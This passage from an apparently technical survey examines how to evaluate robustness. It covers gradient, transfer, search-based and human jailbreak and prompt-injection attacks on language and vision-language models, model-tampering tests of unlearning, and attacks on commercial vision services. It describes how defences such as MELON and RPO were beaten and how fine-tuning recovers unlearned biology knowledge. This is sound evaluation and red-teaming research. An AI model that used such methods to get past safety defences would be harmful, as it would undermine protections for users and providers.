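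The direct and transfer versions of GCG agree on the top model, but R2D2 trains that model to resist GCG in particular. The direct GCG attack succeeded 5.9% of the time on the R2D2 model, 31.8% on Llama 2 7B and 30.2% on Llama 2 13B. But averaged over a wider set of attacks, both Llama 2 models were more robust than the R2D2 model. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, in which another language model writes and revises the prompts. An evaluator who used GCG as the only reference would have wrongly chosen the R2D2 model as the most robust, and the transfer version of GCG would have seemed to confirm that choice.

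### How much the reference can vary

The GCG results for Llama 2 13B show how much a white-box reference for text depends on the setup. Mazeika and colleagues measured a success rate of 30.2%, while Meade and colleagues measured an average rise of 4.0 points. The model gave no harmful answers to Meade and colleagues' requests without an attack, so that rise equals the success rate. Mazeika and colleagues built a separate string for each request, let the model write longer answers, and used a different grader and different requests. The 26-point difference is larger than many of the transfer gaps that such a reference would be used to measure.

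The two Llama 2 models also show that an attack can succeed at similar rates on two models without the same strings working on both. Under the direct attack, their success rates differed by less than two points, but in tests by Meade and colleagues, strings built on one failed on the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that success rates were similar within a family of models but varied widely between families, and that robustness did not correlate with size within a family. If a model has an accessible sibling, the sibling's white-box result may therefore estimate the model's robustness better than a transfer attack built on the sibling, provided the developer trained both in much the same way.

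### When people and text search do better

Nasr and colleagues examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose an attack suited to each defence, gave it a large computing budget, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

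Many of these attacks were query-based and needed no gradients. On MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of known attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an automated search 96%. On RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt, an attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and a gradient attack 96%, so gradient search can still work well against some defences.

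On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. Some of the 31-point difference probably comes from the number and variety of attempts, because the competition had over 500 participants and a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The result also compares people with a search that uses feedback, not with GCG. But Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely outperform the existing automated attacks, including gradient-based ones.

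When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack on an image classifier, the result is a warning sign of gradient masking. The same result is common for language models, where it may show only that searching over tokens is hard, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether a particular defence masks gradients.

For a language model, attack bundling should therefore include text search and human attempts as well as gradient search. Suppose GCG succeeds on 30 of 100 requests, a transfer attack succeeds on 20 of those 30, and human attackers succeed on 90, including all 30. The transfer attack finds two-thirds of the failures that GCG finds, but less than a quarter of all the failures once human attacks are included. The bundle should still include GCG, because Mazeika and colleagues found it the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2.

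Part of a better-informed attacker's advantage comes from knowing the defence rather than the weights. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, runs the model a second time with a different task and checks for suspicious similarities between the two runs. An automated search that didn't know about this check succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge of the defence, it succeeded 95% of the time, still without gradients. If a transfer attack does worse than a direct attack designed around the defence, some of the gap may come from this difference in knowledge.

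### Images that attack vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. They allow a cleaner test of transfer because an attacker can adjust pixels gradually, so gradient search works much better than it does on tokens.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 such models. For each attack, they looked for a single image that would make the model comply with many harmful requests. The language model Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were. The figures below are those scores, so they are not strictly success rates.

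Schaeffer and colleagues built attack images on each of 30 models in turn. The direct attack worked on every model, usually in fewer than 500 steps, but the images had little or no effect on the other models. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the source made no apparent difference. When they built images on groups of eight models, each image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group.

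The group results also help to explain the failure. Finding an image that worked on eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model, so images that break many models exist and are easy to find when the attacker has all the gradients. An attacker without the target's gradients may fail simply because nothing steers the search towards an image that also works on the target.

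Attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. In one experiment, four models started from the same components and initial weights, and three trained on additional data. An image built on the first model raised the scores of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first model. If the first model also started near 15%, the image raised the other models' scores by between a third and three-fifths as much as it raised the first model's.

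Schaeffer and colleagues found that further training weakened transfer. They built an attack image on a model after one pass through its training data and tested it on later versions of the same model. On the version trained for three passes, the score was about 40%, little more than the 30% without an attack. They found no transfer at all between two other models that had the same starting weights but differed in whether training took place in one stage or two.

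Building the images on several close relatives of the target helped a great deal. With eight, the images scored close to the maximum against most targets in this family, but the two-stage model remained an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so an evaluator can't check in advance whether a surrogate is close enough to the target to share its weaknesses.

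These targets are far less robust to white-box attacks than the transfer results suggest. An evaluator who attacked one of them with images optimized on an unrelated open model would conclude that it was safe, even though a direct attack would succeed every time. Schaeffer and colleagues do not rule out broadly transferable images, and a better search might find them.

### Changing the model instead of the input

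Searching for harmful inputs is difficult, so some researchers test a model by altering it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether such tampering can predict how well attacks on the input will work. Tampering includes changing the model's activations (the internal signals it computes while reading a text) or its weights, for instance by fine-tuning it on a few examples.

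Their main experiment tested unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced by eight unlearning methods, and ran five input attacks and six tampering attacks on each. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that someone could misuse. The test has an answer key, so no grader had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The table gives accuracy for the best version from each unlearning method. The original model scored 70%.

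| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than any input attack. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five input attacks. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied an input attack that most of the researchers couldn't see, and the fine-tuning attacks matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

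Che and colleagues therefore propose fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown input attacks might achieve. The estimate may be extremely cautious for RR, where the best input attack raised accuracy by 2 points and the best tampering attack by 40. Either the model is nearly safe from anything a user could type, or the input attacks missed most of what is possible. We can't tell which from the tampering result, because recovering knowledge by changing the weights doesn't prove that any input would elicit it from the unaltered model. The pattern on 64 of 65 versions doesn't guarantee an upper bound on input attacks either.

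The largest tampering effects are also a poor guide to how the models rank under input attacks. Across the eight methods in the table, the Spearman correlation between the rise under the best input attack and the rise under the best tampering attack is only about 0.3. With eight models and rounded scores this figure is imprecise, but it gives little sign that fine-tuning identifies the models most vulnerable to input attacks. Gentler tampering was more informative. Across the 65 versions, the effects of changing activations, removing weights (pruning) and fine-tuning on harmless text tended to rise and fall with those of the input attacks. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning also correlated with the private attack, though less strongly.

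Che and colleagues then used a linear model to predict the worst result from input attacks. With four input attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77, which means the model explained about 59% of the variation. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation rose to 0.83, or about 69% of the variation. If the 65 versions were independent, the 95% interval around 0.83 would run from about 0.73 to 0.89, which includes 0.77. They aren't independent, because most are snapshots from the same eight training runs, so the real uncertainty is larger. If the figures describe the best combinations of four predictors, some of the improvement could also come from choosing among 11 attacks instead of five, which allows many more combinations.

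The evidence for jailbreaks is weaker. Che and colleagues repeated the tests on nine models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to do better than input attacks, but there was no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks overall. With nine models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack. All the models in both experiments descend from a single original model. An evaluator would need to repeat the comparison on other model families before using tampering results to predict how those families respond to input attacks.

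## Deployed systems, where the reference is usually missing

Most commercial models are closed, meaning that customers can send inputs and receive answers but can't access the weights. An outside evaluator can still run a transfer attack on such a model, but usually has no white-box result to compare it with.

A successful attack proves that the service has a weakness, but a failed one could mean either that the target is robust or that the surrogate is a poor match for it. If the service correctly handles 1,000 altered images from one surrogate, that attack's true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, but other attacks might succeed far more often. The service might also resize or filter images before they reach the model.

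### Training a surrogate on the service's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked digit classifiers on three commercial platforms: MetaMind, Amazon and Google. They used only the label that the service gave each image. Their surrogate learned from those labels, which makes this a hybrid attack:

1. Collect 100 or so images of digits.
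2. Ask the service to label them, and train a surrogate on the labels.
3. Make a new image from each existing one by taking a small step in the direction that most changes the surrogate's score for the service's label.
4. Add the new images to the old ones, and repeat from step 2.

With $F$ for the surrogate's scores, $\tilde O(x)$ for the service's label and $\lambda$ for the step size, the new image is

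$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)$$

These steps follow the directions in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, where labels best help locate the service's decision boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

They then altered 10,000 test digits with a single gradient step on the surrogate. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of them when the surrogate started from 150 MNIST images, and 78.72% when it started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn themselves. They got error rates of 96.19% on Amazon and 88.94% on Google with a simpler surrogate and only 800 queries.

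These rates are weak evidence about the companies' own products, because Papernot and colleagues had uploaded MNIST and let each platform train a classifier on it automatically. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for users' own data, whereas Google Cloud Vision comes pre-trained on large amounts of Google's data. The perturbation budget was also 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about 76/255.

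Papernot and colleagues could compare surrogate and direct attacks only on models they trained locally. Two of these were adversarially trained and differed only in their training budget. At an attack budget of 0.4, the surrogate attack succeeded 71.25% of the time on the model trained at 0.15, compared with 43.29% for the direct attack. On the model trained at 0.3, it succeeded 10.30% of the time, compared with 29.56%. The direct attack was apparently a single gradient step, so it was a weak reference, yet the surrogate attack outperformed it on only one of the two models.

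### Commercial vision services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested four ready-made services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Aliyun. They combined different surrogates and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings, and ran each on 200 photographs of objects. They also tested gender classification on every service except Google's.

Deciding whether an attack had worked was hard because these services return several labels with confidence scores. A photograph of a baseball might be labelled "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand and ignored labels below a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two.

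The table gives their results for objects. The first column of figures gives the average share of altered images for which the service returned no acceptable label, and the second gives the share for which it repeated the surrogate's wrong label. The last column gives the error rate under random noise. The researchers made the noise by moving every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate.

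| Service | Errors under surrogate attacks | Surrogate's wrong label repeated | Errors under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Noise generated without gradients did more damage to every service than the average surrogate attack, partly because some of the attacks make only the smallest change that fools the surrogate. But Mao and colleagues report that the noise also beat many attacks with the same per-pixel limit, so the low error rates for AWS and Aliyun are poor evidence of robustness.

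The services' ranking also depends on the measure. Aliyun makes the fewest errors under surrogate attacks, but more than AWS under noise. Baidu has the second-highest error rate but repeats the surrogate's wrong label least often. Mao and colleagues advise against using these figures to compare the services, because the results depend on their choice of classes and their label lists.

They also checked whether six findings from laboratory studies held on the services:

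| Laboratory finding | Result on the services | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones, and the Carlini–Wagner attack transfers worst | Single-step attacks did better, and Carlini–Wagner did poorly | Yes |
| Untargeted attacks transfer easily and targeted ones almost never | Both kinds had some success | Partly |
| A larger limit per pixel greatly improves transfer | The $\ell_2$ length of the change mattered much more | Partly |
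| Simpler surrogates work better | A medium depth sometimes worked best | No |
| Surrogates from the VGG family work best | No family was clearly best | No |
| A wider gap between the surrogate's top two class scores improves transfer | The gap between probabilities was a better predictor | No |

The first finding may not apply to better-tuned iterative attacks, since Mao and colleagues kept each algorithm's settings fixed. They measured complexity by counting layers and parameters, so their result on simpler surrogates doesn't directly contradict Demontis and colleagues, who measured it by how much a surrogate's loss varies between training sets.

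In a regression on the object results, the choice of service explained about 65% of the variation in error rates and the attack algorithm another 24%. The surrogate's training and depth added only about 1%. However, all the surrogates in this regression were ResNets trained or fine-tuned on the same ten classes, so the choice of surrogate might have mattered more if the range had been wider.

### Closed multimodal models

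More recent attacks target models that describe or answer questions about images. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered each of 1,000 images so that the target would describe a different, chosen image. They computed the changes using five open models, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the target's descriptions of the altered and chosen images a similarity score of at least 0.5.

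The table shows success rates for the paper's own attack (IAU-FOA) and the two strongest earlier attacks. All three used the same surrogates, budget and number of steps.

| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
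| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Another attack, COA, succeeded on only 0.1% of images against GPT-5.4 with the same surrogates and budget. Small design choices can also change the success rate a lot. When Jia and colleagues stopped varying the image's brightness and colour during the search, IAU-FOA's average success rate across six closed models fell from 85.5% to 67.5% on 100 image pairs.

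The attack also affects which model looks more robust. Gemini 3.5 Flash looks more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under M-Attack-v2 but less robust under the other two attacks, and the same reversal occurs between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. MPCAttack's success rate is 28 points lower on GPT-5.4 than on Gemini 3.5 Flash, but IAU-FOA's is only 10 points lower, so GPT-5.4's apparent advantage was largely due to the weakness of the earlier attack. Without a white-box reference, no one can tell how much of the remaining difference would disappear under a stronger attack.

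Results also depend on the success criterion. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that an older attack, M-Attack, succeeded 0.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 at a similarity threshold of 0.9. In Jia and colleagues' test, M-Attack succeeded 21.9% of the time. The average similarity scores in the two studies were nearly the same, at 0.268 and 0.255, so the threshold probably explains most of the difference.

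*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used a single open surrogate, ALBEF, to attack small models from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 series, and concluded that the GPT-5 series is more robust. That may be true, but the result could also arise because ALBEF has more in common with the GPT-4.1 models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) drew the safer conclusion that newer closed models may still be vulnerable, based on success rates of 69.20% on Claude 4.6 and 76.50% on Claude 4.7.

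### Choosing surrogates by similarity

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing surrogates by how similar their internal representations are to the target's. Their measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). In its simplest form, an evaluator runs the same $n$ images through both models and records the activations of one layer in each. For each model, the evaluator subtracts every unit's average activation, then builds an $n\times n$ table of how similarly the layer responds to each pair of images, using the dot product of their activations. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, $K$ and $L$:

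$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

For example, suppose each layer has one unit and the images show two dogs and two cats. The first model's unit outputs 1 for both dogs and −1 for both cats. The second model's unit outputs 1 for both dogs and one of the cats, and −1 for the other cat. The CKA score is 1/3. It would be 1 if the second model also separated the dogs from the cats, and 0 if it grouped each dog with a different cat.

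Cox and Bunzel suggest testing with at least three surrogates, and preferably five or more. At least one should have a CKA score of about 0.55 or higher with the target, and at least one should score about 0.35 or lower. The similar surrogates are likely to share the target's weaknesses, while the dissimilar ones might reveal others. They would then use a regression to estimate the risk from transfer attacks.

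The thresholds come from *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared convolutional image networks. Similarity scores for pairs of networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Both thresholds are two standard deviations from the mean, so few pairs would qualify. DenseNets scored low with every other architecture, so an evaluator testing a DenseNet might find no similar surrogate outside the DenseNet family.

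Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict how often attacks would transfer. They report over 90% accuracy for black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The tree does not predict white-box success. In their tests, direct attacks had fairly consistent success rates across networks, while the rates for some transferred attacks varied widely. An accurate prediction of transfer may therefore be of little use for estimating worst-case robustness.

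CKA also leaves out much of what determines transfer. It compares activations on a fixed set of images, whereas an attack depends on how the models respond to small changes in those images. Two layers could have identical activations on every test image but very different gradients. Mao and colleagues had found that similarity is hard to define for this purpose. Pretrained surrogates were about 5% more accurate, and the services repeated these surrogates' wrong labels more often but made slightly fewer errors overall.

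Cox and Bunzel ran no experiments, so they did not compare their method's estimates with white-box results. Outsiders can't use the method on a closed service, because computing CKA requires the target's activations. It is intended for organisations testing their own models before release, who could also run a white-box attack. The method might help them estimate the risk from outsiders, but it doesn't replace the missing white-box reference.

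### Calibrating on open models

An outside evaluator can run both transfer and white-box attacks on open models that resemble the closed one. If the transfer attack finds an average share $\bar s$ of the white-box attack's successes on the open models, and succeeds at a rate $p_{\text{transfer}}$ on the closed model, the estimated white-box success rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{white}}=\frac{p_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar s}$$

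This assumes that the surrogate matches the closed model about as well as it matches the open ones. The evaluator can test this by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its white-box result from the others. The table shows the results of this test for the seven defended ImageNet models in *RobustBlack* that have published figures for every attack. Each model has two predictions, one from the average of the ten transfer attacks and one from Square, the query-based attack.

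| Model left out | Actual AutoAttack success | Predicted from transfer | Predicted from Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 51% | 48% | 61% |
| ResNet50 | 44% | 72% | 47% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 43% | 62% | 44% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28% | 24% | 25% |
| Swin-B | 27% | 16% | 25% |
| Swin-L | 26% | 22% | 25% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 26% | 20% | 24% |

Predictions from transfer attacks are off by an average of 11 points. An evaluator who ignored the transfer results and always guessed the average of the other six models would do equally well. For the ensemble, which isn't in the table, calibration on these seven models predicts a 68% success rate, but AutoAttack's actual rate is 25%.

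Square's predictions are wrong by only 3 points on average, so calibrating a query-based attack is probably the better choice if a service returns scores and allows about 1,000 queries per image. Seven models are too few to establish how large the errors usually are, and a real closed target would be harder to predict because the evaluator might not know whether it is defended.

The evaluator should also choose the open models carefully. Jia and colleagues tested their attack on six open models, and a white-box attack on those models could calibrate the results. But two of the six are larger versions of InternVL3, whose smallest version was one of the surrogates. If transfer works unusually well within a family, including them would make the attack look more complete than it is on unrelated closed models.

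### Who should have access to the weights

The provider could run the white-box attack on the actual model and publish the result without revealing the weights. But outsiders would have to trust that the provider attacked the deployed version, tried hard enough and reported all its results. Even well-intentioned developers often attack their own defences too weakly, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues found with the 13 defences they re-examined. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by writing the attack for the provider to run and asking for the result on every input, so that anyone could compare the results with those of a transfer attack.

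Another option is to give outside auditors access to the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. The results on defended image classifiers and open vision-language models support this for worst-case robustness, because an auditor who relied on transfer attacks could have passed models that direct attacks broke.

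*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. A black-box audit gives concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. It works whatever the model's internal design, is easy to repeat, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two positions are compatible and differ mainly in emphasis, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access.

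The main risk of giving auditors wider access is that the weights leak, which would let anyone who obtained them run white-box attacks. A leak would matter most for a model whose protection depends on secrecy, such as PubDef. A provider could instead let auditors work on its own computers, or send them gradients without the weights. Auditors would then have to trust that the provider had connected them to the right model, and anyone who misused the connection could attack the model using gradients alone.

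Black-box testing is still needed when an auditor has access to the weights. A deployed service may include filters and preprocessing that the weights don't contain, so a white-box attack on the model alone could find failures that never reach users. An auditor with both kinds of access could use the weights to build the attack, then submit the altered inputs to the live service. Inputs that fool the model but not the service would show how much the filters and preprocessing protect against this attack, though an attacker who knew about them might still get past them.
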